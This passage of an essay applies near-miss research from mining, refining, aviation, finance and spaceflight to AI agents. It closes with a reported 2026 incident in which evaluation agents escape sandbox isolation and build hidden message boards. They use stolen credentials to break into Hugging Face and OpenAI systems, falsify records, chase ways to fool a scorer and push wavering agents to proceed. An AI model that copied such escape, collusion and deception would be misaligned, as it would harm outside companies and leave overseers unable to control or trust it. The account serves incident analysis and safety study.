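| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Large mines have more events of every kind, which explains much of the link in the first column. The second column still shows a weak link between near misses and deaths. If a mine has a one in 300 chance of a death next year, ten more near misses would raise the chance to about one in 250. A manager could hardly notice this change at a single mine, but a regulator that oversees thousands could use it to decide where to send inspectors.

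The results do not support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate from the first column that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury. But effects in their model multiply, so the number is closer to 25, or about 16 using the second column.

The near misses were also unusually serious. American mines must report certain dangerous events, such as explosions and unplanned roof falls, even when nobody is hurt. About three-quarters of the 22,140 near misses were falls of the roof or rock face, which could easily have killed someone. Minor injuries were less useful for predicting deaths. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, mines that lost between one and 16 days to injuries in a year were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that lost none. Mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a death as mines that lost none.

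Yorio and Moore conclude that mines can reduce the risk of deaths by reducing less serious events. Their data show only that the two are correlated. A mine with crumbling rock or careless managers would have many near misses and many deaths, and reducing the near misses would prevent deaths only if it also addressed those causes. Yorio and Moore did not compare the causes of near misses with the causes of deaths.

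### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's injury rate had been falling, which managers took as a sign that the plant was becoming safer.

Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents that hurt one person at a time. Keeping dangerous substances inside pipes and tanks is a separate job, which engineers call process safety. A refinery that installs handrails but postpones repairs to its level gauges will have fewer injuries while the risk of an explosion grows. Wright describes a 1993 study of chemical plants that found no correlation between time lost to injuries and leaks of dangerous substances, either within companies or between them. Hale found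 that nearly all the injuries that led to lost working time at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs.

Texas City did have relevant near misses. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. A large refinery has far more injuries than that, so combining the eight incidents with injuries in a single safety total would have hidden them.

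### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with a passenger jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, then looked for earlier close encounters. According to GPB, a public broadcaster, the NTSB counted 15,214 such encounters between commercial aircraft and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024, during 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings.

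The large number may include many routine encounters in busy airspace where pilots could see each other. According to Airways, an aviation magazine, an encounter counted if the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, which is about one case for every 11,000 take-offs and landings, or slightly more than two a month. Airways also reports that from 2011 to 2024, aircraft collision-avoidance systems gave at least one alert a month because of a helicopter.

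The warning was therefore available in data from an existing voluntary safety reporting system. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages American airspace, for failing over several years to recognise the danger.

But investigators counted these encounters because a collision had followed. The same kind of selection can make random fluctuations before a population collapse look like warnings. We can't judge the Washington count without knowing how many other airports had similar counts and no collision. If 20 others each had 85 serious encounters in the same 39 months, there would have been one collision per 1,800 or so encounters, and each airport could expect a collision roughly every 70 years. If no other airport came close to 85, Washington's count would have set it apart.

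Even one collision every 70 years may be far too many, and regulators had a stronger argument than the number of near misses. The NTSB noted that a helicopter flying at the route's maximum permitted altitude, 200 feet, could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33. Anyone could have worked this out before any near miss occurred by comparing the helicopter route with the landing path. The near misses then showed how often aircraft came close to losing that separation. In March 2025 the NTSB called the arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" and asked for a ban on helicopters near the airport when that runway was in use.

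Investigators ultimately blamed airspace design, weak safety oversight, air traffic control procedures and collision-avoidance technology. In simulations, a system that displays the positions of nearby aircraft could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the NTSB made 50 recommendations, but that by late July 2026 the House and Senate had not agreed on a law to carry them out.

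### Very fast price changes

Interacting algorithms can produce far more near misses than aircraft do. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; a version appeared in a journal in 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps and falls. They counted cases where a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 12 per trading day. Some lasted 25 milliseconds, too short for any person to react.

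They attribute the events to trading programs crowding into a limited number of strategies. In their model, if 1,000 programs acted independently, the number buying and the number selling would typically differ by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the programs shared only 16 strategies, many would act together and the difference would be at least 144. With 10,000 programs, the two figures would be 100 and about 1,440. Adding programs therefore makes the swings grow much faster when the programs share a few strategies. The same could happen with AI agents that run on a few models.

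Johnson and colleagues also suggested that the events were linked to the 2008 financial crisis. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, which were at the centre of the crisis. They compared the events to tiny cracks that appear in an aircraft's body before a large piece breaks off.

The evidence for this striking comparison is weak. Bank shares swung widely during the crisis, which made the fixed 0.8% threshold easier to cross, so the crisis could have caused many of the fast events. The study also covers only one crisis, so it cannot show how often a rise in such events is followed by calm.

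Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) dispute the mechanism. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, they studied the four most volatile months of the same period and blamed market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. American rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so traders could use a special kind of order to trade quickly through several worse prices at one exchange. This could move the price sharply if few other offers were waiting.

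Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, also point to a shortage of offers. They examined 100 heavily traded shares in each of two later years. The largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began. They think traders cancel offers, briefly leaving so few that even an ordinary order can move the price a long way. If so, it matters little whether a person or a program sends the order.

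The count of fast events rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, when a rush of buying put pressure on investors who had bet against certain companies. Even without these, the number nearly doubled, and no financial collapse like that of 2008 followed. One such year does not disprove a link, but it suggests that the number of fast events is a poor predictor of a crisis. The widening price gap may be more useful, because a thin market is part of how fast events happen.

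### When near misses predict, and what changes with AI agents

Near misses are more useful as warnings of an accident when four conditions hold: they follow the same causal path as the accident, people report them honestly, the number of opportunities for failure is known, and the system stays much the same. All four are harder to meet with AI agents, because the model behind an agent may change every few months.

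To account for the causal path, a company has to sort its near misses by the harm they could have caused. Suppose a new model cuts the number of formatting mistakes the lamp shops' purchasing agent makes from 500 a month to 100, but the bank still stops three oversized payments a month. The total number of near misses has fallen, but the shops are no safer from the loss that worries them most. Relying on the total would mislead them, just as relying on injury rates misled managers at Texas City.

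Near misses that reveal faults in permissions, limits and tools should stay informative for longer than those that reveal a model's habits, because such faults can remain after the model is replaced. A spending cap that applies to each lamp instead of each order has the same flaw whichever model places the order. A habit of misreading a particular column heading may disappear with the old model, and the new one may have a different habit that nobody has seen. The three exceptions in the railway study are a reason for caution here too, since a new model will meet many situations unfamiliar to it or to the people supervising it.

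Exposure is easy to measure for one agent, because the company can count tasks. If near misses rise from 10 in 1,000 tasks to 15 in 3,000, the rate has halved. Exposure is harder to measure for interactions between agents. Ten agents that can all message each other form 45 pairs, while 20 agents form 190. A company that doubles its agents could therefore see about four times as many near misses between them, even if no agent has become worse. Counting messages or shared actions would measure exposure better than counting agents.

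The third condition, a stable system, is probably the hardest for AI agents to meet. Suppose a company records 20 near misses a month and its provider replaces the model every four months, which gives it 80 near misses per model. If none of them led to an accident, the true chance that such an event causes an accident could still be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 4%. If the next model produces 60 near misses from the same amount of work, the fall could easily be due to chance. The company may be using a third model by the time it has enough data to be sure.

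The company could combine data from several models, but only if it has evidence that they fail in similar ways. It could also keep the inputs from old near misses and run them on each new model before using it. That would show whether known failures have gone away, but it wouldn't identify new ones.

Even trained professionals find honest reporting difficult. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an earlier study in which 76.5% of hospital nurses did not report near misses. The reasons nurses gave included not recognising the event as a near miss, doubting that a report would help, and fearing the consequences. Staff who do report can also exaggerate. In the British railway scheme, staff rated a third of the incidents they reported as potentially fatal, and Wright suspects that some did so to make sure managers took them seriously.

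An AI agent has no career to protect, but it can still fail to notice an error or describe a failed task as complete. Training can also make error counts harder to interpret, because a model rewarded for producing fewer error reports may learn either to make fewer errors or to report fewer of them.

A company can estimate what share of errors gets reported by planting some. If its agents and staff report 60 out of 100 planted errors, 30 reports of real errors suggest that about 50 occurred, provided the planted errors are as easy to notice as the real ones. The company would have to repeat the check whenever it changes models. A new model that reports 90% of errors instead of 60% would raise the number of reports by half, even if it made as many errors as the old one.

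## Why people read near misses as proof of safety

Staff who report every near miss may still conclude that the system is safer than they had thought, and sometimes they are right. An event that ends without harm is evidence that the system works, but it may also show that most of its barriers failed. The right conclusion depends largely on how complete the record of the event is.

### How one event can lower or raise the estimated risk

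Suppose a company does not know whether its chain of AI agents is sound or fragile, and considers the two equally likely. When a fault occurs, a sound chain has an accident 1% of the time and a fragile one 50% of the time. One day a fault occurs and no accident follows. Someone who knows only this outcome should compare how often each kind of chain would have avoided an accident: 99% of the time if sound and 50% if fragile. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives the new chance that the chain is fragile:

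(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 34%

The company would be right to feel safer. Now suppose it also has a log, which shows that two of the three barriers failed and only the last one held. A fragile chain would produce this event 40% of the time and a sound chain 2% of the time, so the chance of fragility rises:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

| What the company knows | Chance that the chain is fragile | Chance that the next fault causes an accident |
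|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 26% |
| No accident | 34% | 17% |
| No accident, and at least two barriers held | 9% | 6% |
| No accident, but only the last barrier held | 95% | 48% |

Without the log, the company cannot tell the last two cases apart, and its 34% is an average of the two.

People who take comfort because the last barrier held have only weak evidence of safety. In this example, the failure of two barriers would raise the chance of fragility to 97%, and the success of the third lowers it only to 95%.

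The gap widens with repeated faults. After five faults without an accident, someone who counted only outcomes would put the chance that the chain was fragile at about 3%. If all five had been near misses of this kind, someone who had read the log would be almost certain that it was fragile.

### Experiments on near misses

People often judge near misses by their outcome alone. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and only a failure changed the ratings significantly.

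In further experiments, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and received estimates of the risk of wheel damage. Those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They also considered whether participants were treating the rover's survival of several storms as evidence that it was tougher than its designers thought, but that could justify taking more risk only if it lowered their estimate.

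How people interpret a near miss also affects how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. Dillon calls such events "resilient" near misses in *Close encounters* and contrasts them with "vulnerable" ones, which show how harm almost happened. A homeowner whose house comes through a storm untouched is likely to feel reassured, but is more likely to prepare for the next storm if a tree landed a metre from the bedroom.

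Expertise did not remove the bias. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a study in which both the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters chose less insurance if they had experienced a near miss. But most of this research uses imagined situations, where a bad choice has little or no consequence for participants, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real organisations.

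People may also trust the lessons of success more than those of failure. Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026), in *Learning in a noisy world*, showed 412 people the same message asking a seller for a 20% discount. Those told that it had worked rated how much it taught them about negotiating at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 2.71 among those told that it had failed. This may be reasonable, since a success would be more informative if most such requests fail. But it suggests that people may learn too much from a lucky success. The researchers have so far only proposed the experiments that would test this directly.

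Real airlines learn more from some kinds of near miss than from others. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied American carriers using aviation's broad definition of a near miss, which covers any event short of an accident that affected safety or could have done so. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), the airlines learned from kinds of near miss that had led to accidents before, such as fires on board and ice on the wings. They paid less attention to kinds that had not yet caused an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. Part of the difference may be that past accidents had already taught airlines to deal with fire and ice. The pattern is still worrying for AI agents, because few kinds of failure among them have caused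 an accident that would make them look serious.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the boosters' joints. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, each time NASA and Thiokol found damage, they increased the amount they considered acceptable.

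On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. Each joint had a second ring as a backup, but by the end of 1982 NASA managers had accepted that rising pressure could bend the joint and keep the backup from sealing. NASA then waived its requirement for a backup. After more damage in February 1984, engineers calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. This margin of 0.005 inches became part of the case for continuing to fly.

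The American sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. People repeatedly redefine an unexpected result as acceptable, until it no longer seems unexpected. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings were hard to read at the time. Every safe return supported the belief that the damage was harmless. Flights with less damage or none often followed damaged ones, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that a repeat seemed unlikely, and some became so frequent that it looked like normal operation.

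A fuller comparison would have shown that trouble was more common when the joints were cold. The commission's table covers 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. On seven of them, the kind of joint that failed on *Challenger* showed damage or signs of hot gas. Those seven included all four flights with joints colder than 66°F (19°C), but only three of the 19 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer. The pattern is hard to see in the seven flights alone, because their joint temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F (12°C to 24°C). *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F (−1°C).

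All four cold flights came after NASA raised the air pressure it used to test the seals for leaks, and the commission found that the higher pressure probably increased the damage by blowing holes in the protective putty. But the change in testing does not explain the whole pattern, because among the 15 flights that followed it, all four cold flights had trouble and only two of the 11 others did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the six with trouble would have been about 1%. Engineers needed to include the flights without trouble to see this.

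The Presidential Commission and Vaughan explain the Challenger failure differently. The commission found that the people who approved the launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. This suggests that better reporting would have helped. Vaughan argues that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage and that the problem was how they defined the risk. Both can be partly right, since a manager may know that O-rings get damaged without knowing how badly or when.

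Later events favour Vaughan's explanation. After the accident, NASA set up systems to record every anomaly and track trends. But foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle, and staff again came to treat this as routine. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*. A few days after the shuttle was lost, the programme's manager told reporters that foam was probably not the cause, because "we were comfortable with it."

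### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On 28 October 2018, during a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. An extra pilot happened to be in the cockpit. The crew eventually cut power to the motor MCAS was using and continued to Jakarta.

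The crew's written report on the Bali flight mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings, but not the nose-down movements or how the crew had stopped them and saved the aircraft. Mechanics therefore worked on the speed and altitude instruments. The next morning the same aircraft had the same problem and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the nose moved down on its own, but the order did not mention MCAS. On 3 December, an FAA analysis estimated that the flaw would cause 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA still allowed the aircraft to fly. Aerospace America reports that the agency's head, Steve Dickson,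 later defended this decision by saying that the November order had been enough.

One reason to wait was that Boeing expected to fix the software soon. In late November, one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. Flying for six more weeks was still a high risk for an airliner. If the 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of a crash in that time would be about 6%, or less because the fleet was still growing.

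The estimate also depended on an optimistic assumption. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to respond correctly within ten seconds. At that rate, the chance of a crash within the first two flights with the fault would be only about 2%, yet an aircraft crashed on the second flight known to have had it. Either the assumption was too optimistic, or many other crews had coped with the fault without anyone recording it.

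Boeing also had direct evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing could find no record that it had told the FAA. The committee's staff asked the FAA's top safety official whether the agency's findings after the first crash, such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor, had raised serious red flags. He said they had not, because the design relied on pilots to step in.

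On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. An independent review in 2022 criticised the FAA's method of estimating risk for using subjective judgements instead of data.

### Learning from one event, or none

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had one accident and one near miss to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from so few events. One strategy is to collect more details of each event and more interpretations of them. The lamp shops' bad week was a single event, but it revealed two faulty barriers and one that worked.

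The other strategy is to imagine events that could have happened. The shops could learn about an accident without having one by asking what would have happened if the order had been for $90,000, which is too little to trigger the bank's rule.

Both strategies have drawbacks. More details about one event are not the same as more events, and a group with many details can usually build several convincing stories. March and colleagues point out that a near collision in the air is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can avoid it. They also distinguish getting people to agree on an interpretation from getting it right. For example, NASA's staff largely agreed, wrongly, that O-ring damage was acceptable.

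One safeguard is to write down what each interpretation predicts about the next event. Suppose one manager thinks the bank's rule reliably catches bad orders, and another thinks it caught this one only because the order was large. They can test the rule with a smaller simulated order, for $90,000, instead of arguing about the real one.

### Reacting too much

An organisation can also take near misses too seriously. In the Bayesian example, the log was alarming because a sound chain would rarely lose two barriers and be saved by the last one. If that happened to a sound chain 30% of the time instead of 2%, the same log would raise the chance that the chain was fragile only from 50% to 57%. A company that shut down its agents after every such near miss would lose a lot of work and learn little.

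Constant warnings also wear people out. Hospital staff who hear monitor alarms all day, most of them false, respond more slowly or turn the volume down. This alarm fatigue is rational up to a point, because if nearly all past alarms were false, the next one probably is too. But staff may also stop checking the few alarms that matter. An AI agent that asks a person to approve every small step could create the same habit.

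False alarms don't always have this effect. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year. A study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, cited by Dillon, found that the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. But hurricanes are rare and highly visible, and people may be less patient with an alarm that sounds every hour.

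A company can reduce both errors by deciding in advance how much to spend in response to each kind of near miss. Suppose pausing the purchasing agent and repairing the weak barriers would cost the lamp shops $2,000, and a bad payment would cost them $240,000. In the earlier example, a near miss with one barrier remaining had a 5% chance of ending in an accident, so one repeat would cost $12,000 on average, and the shops should pause the agent. With two barriers remaining, the chance was 0.25% and the average cost $600, so they could wait for the next scheduled repair unless they expected several repeats.

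### What might help

Of the remedies, describing what almost happened has the most direct experimental support. The sentence "the bank stopped the payment" encourages readers to feel relieved. The writer could instead report that two of three barriers had failed and that the shops would have lost $240,000 without the third. This takes almost no effort, but the experiments measured people's immediate choices, so they do not show whether the effect lasts. Readers would probably start to discount dramatic wording if every report used it.

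Dillon and Tinsley suggest holding managers accountable for near misses as well as failures. This is sound if it means judging decisions by what managers knew at the time. But if managers expect punishment, they have a reason to hide near misses, which is why some industries use confidential reporting. Reviewers could instead judge decisions before learning how they turned out, which would remove the outcome's influence without blaming anyone.

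Madsen also recommends looking for events an industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen often. A company could keep a record of the limits it set when it introduced an agent and compare them with what it tolerates now. If its staff once investigated every payment the bank held and now investigate one in ten, someone should be able to say what evidence justified the change.

None of this helps unless someone has the authority to stop the work. After *Challenger*, the commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at each centre were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. The question of whether to stop work also arises for AI developers. The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, for example, involved a decision by OpenAI not to stop a run.

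## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the events before it

A security alert led staff at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to a group of AI agents that were using an internal service in ways nobody intended. On 27 June 2026, the staff on call advised that the agents' test run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, without instructions from any person, agents taking the same test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

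Most of the public evidence appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, gave an outside view of the most intense week in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It carried out the investigation with Redwood Research after OpenAI offered both groups access.

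### How OpenAI isolated its agents

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it switched off the safeguards used in its public products and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended agents on different tasks to work alone.

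The agents could still install software packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Many agents shared a login, and Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. Artifactory could also reach the internet to fetch packages, so the agents' isolation from each other and from the outside world both depended on it. OpenAI's training runs used this environment too, and the trouble started in those runs.

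### Notes between agents

On 8 May, an agent in a training run was assigned to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. The network barrier blocked it, but the agent left a file behind. OpenAI mentions no alert or human review at the time.

On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and began writing their own. The agents were meant to be separate, but no control enforced this, and their shared login let them read and write in Artifactory. OpenAI again reports no alert, and training continued.

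By 26 May, agents had bypassed the network controls and reached the internet, partly by using information from this message board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access. This was the fullest warning so far, because both kinds of isolation had failed and people had seen it. It came 46 days before the intrusion. OpenAI's account does not record what the team decided or whom it told, but the training runs continued.

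Before the July intrusion, agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts without any person intending it. On 13 May and again on 26 May, agents with permitted access to parts of the web used login tokens they had found exposed online. On 26 May they also created a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between these events and the July intrusion.

### The alert and the outage

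On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the test and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network, but the on-call staff made the wrong decision and let the run continue.

OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have thought that looking for security flaws was roughly what agents were supposed to do in a security test. They may also have felt reassured because nothing had broken, as people often do after a near miss.

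Few barriers remained, because the agents were in contact with each other and had a route through the network. The main protection left was the security of whatever outside system they reached. Even if the staff had counted the remaining barriers, they would have underestimated the danger, because responders did not discover the administrator-level access until 5 July.

They discovered it because the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and made it unavailable. The security team now had an outage, an unauthorised account and clear signs of a break-in. The team took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the known route to administrator control. The rebuilt service started empty, which erased the message board.

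These repairs closed the routes that responders knew about but did not change the impossible tasks, the models' tendencies or the use of one service by many agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know that the board existed or understand why the communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June.

On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which could have made the repair look successful. OpenAI resumed the evaluations the next day.

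### The intrusion

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some bypassed the new controls and reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC). By that evening, agents had set up new message boards. On 10 July, one agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found online.

Early on 11 July, agents bypassed Hugging Face's controls and obtained confidential data from a production server. That afternoon they began running commands on the server. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 servers, collected production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these evaluations.

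OpenAI did not knowingly stop the intrusion either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them but could not find out which. The damage might have been worse if they had kept running. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. At 12:03 on 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents were now breaking into the research systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. That would be quick for many human investigations, but it was slow compared with the agents, which had read 956 stored secrets in that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks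 before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials from OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably looking at the same event.

### What connected the agents

The difficulty of the tasks gave many agents the same reason to look for help. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

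Some of the solved tasks may have been impossible too. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. That is well above 22%, so models had probably found some of the earlier "correct" answers in other ways.

Training rewarded agents for bypassing controls. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It bypassed a control, copied the original and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the intrusion and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

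That model was for internal research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. It had trained while the first message board existed. Wiping the board in July removed the messages but not what the model had learned, and the day after the evaluations resumed, agents running on the model found a new way to leave each other notes. Every agent that runs on a model has the habits the model picked up in training, so a cascade during training can become a common-cause failure afterwards.

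It is unclear how much this contributed, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model trained without the board. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, so agents could take part without running on the internal model.

The agents also spread a mistake. Within hours of finding each other, they worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But from the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had reached the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this imagined check worked and how to fool it, though OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. As in the experiments with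 planted errors, the false claim was plausible and fitted the agents' task, and hundreds of agents acted on it.

An agent's own judgement can be a barrier, but other agents could weaken it. One agent wrote that it should not harm a real outside system, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A small minority of agents refused, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

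### METR's figures and the limits of its access

METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files.

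These figures do not give a usable propagation rate. Every agent on the board could read the same post, so one discovery could recruit hundreds of them, and many already had their own reason to look for help. Agents had also started a separate board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. Two independent starts in one evening suggest a common cause, and also that deleting one board would not have delayed the agents for long.

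METR's evidence has several limits:

- Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that the report notes any important removals.
- They saw about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, but only one from before OpenAI erased the first board. They could not run the internal model themselves.
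- The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught errors in this work and could not rule out deliberate deception.
- At least 96 transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified. Those that METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but it may have missed better ones.

METR is probably right about the broad pattern, since it had both the messages and the transcripts, and it estimates that it saw over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Its account of particular motives is less reliable, because the agents it used for analysis tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

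The bigger gap is in the evidence about the warnings. Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge its decisions. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary published the same day says "should have". The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

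Some outside reporting supports the view that people missed clear warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times investigation, which found that two employees had told executives months earlier that new models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. If this is accurate, the lack of monitoring was partly a choice to put speed first.

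A later dispute could make such evidence harder to get. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that one of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI, which did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident, says the three broke its rules on handling information. The three fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving outside investigators less access.

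### Rare accident or early warning?

OpenAI's technical report calls the intrusion "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it lists are impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

Some evidence supports this reading. The agents ran without the instructions and checks that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later designed a test and found that adding its normal product set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. An ordinary customer's agent would also rarely get as much time to work on an impossible problem.

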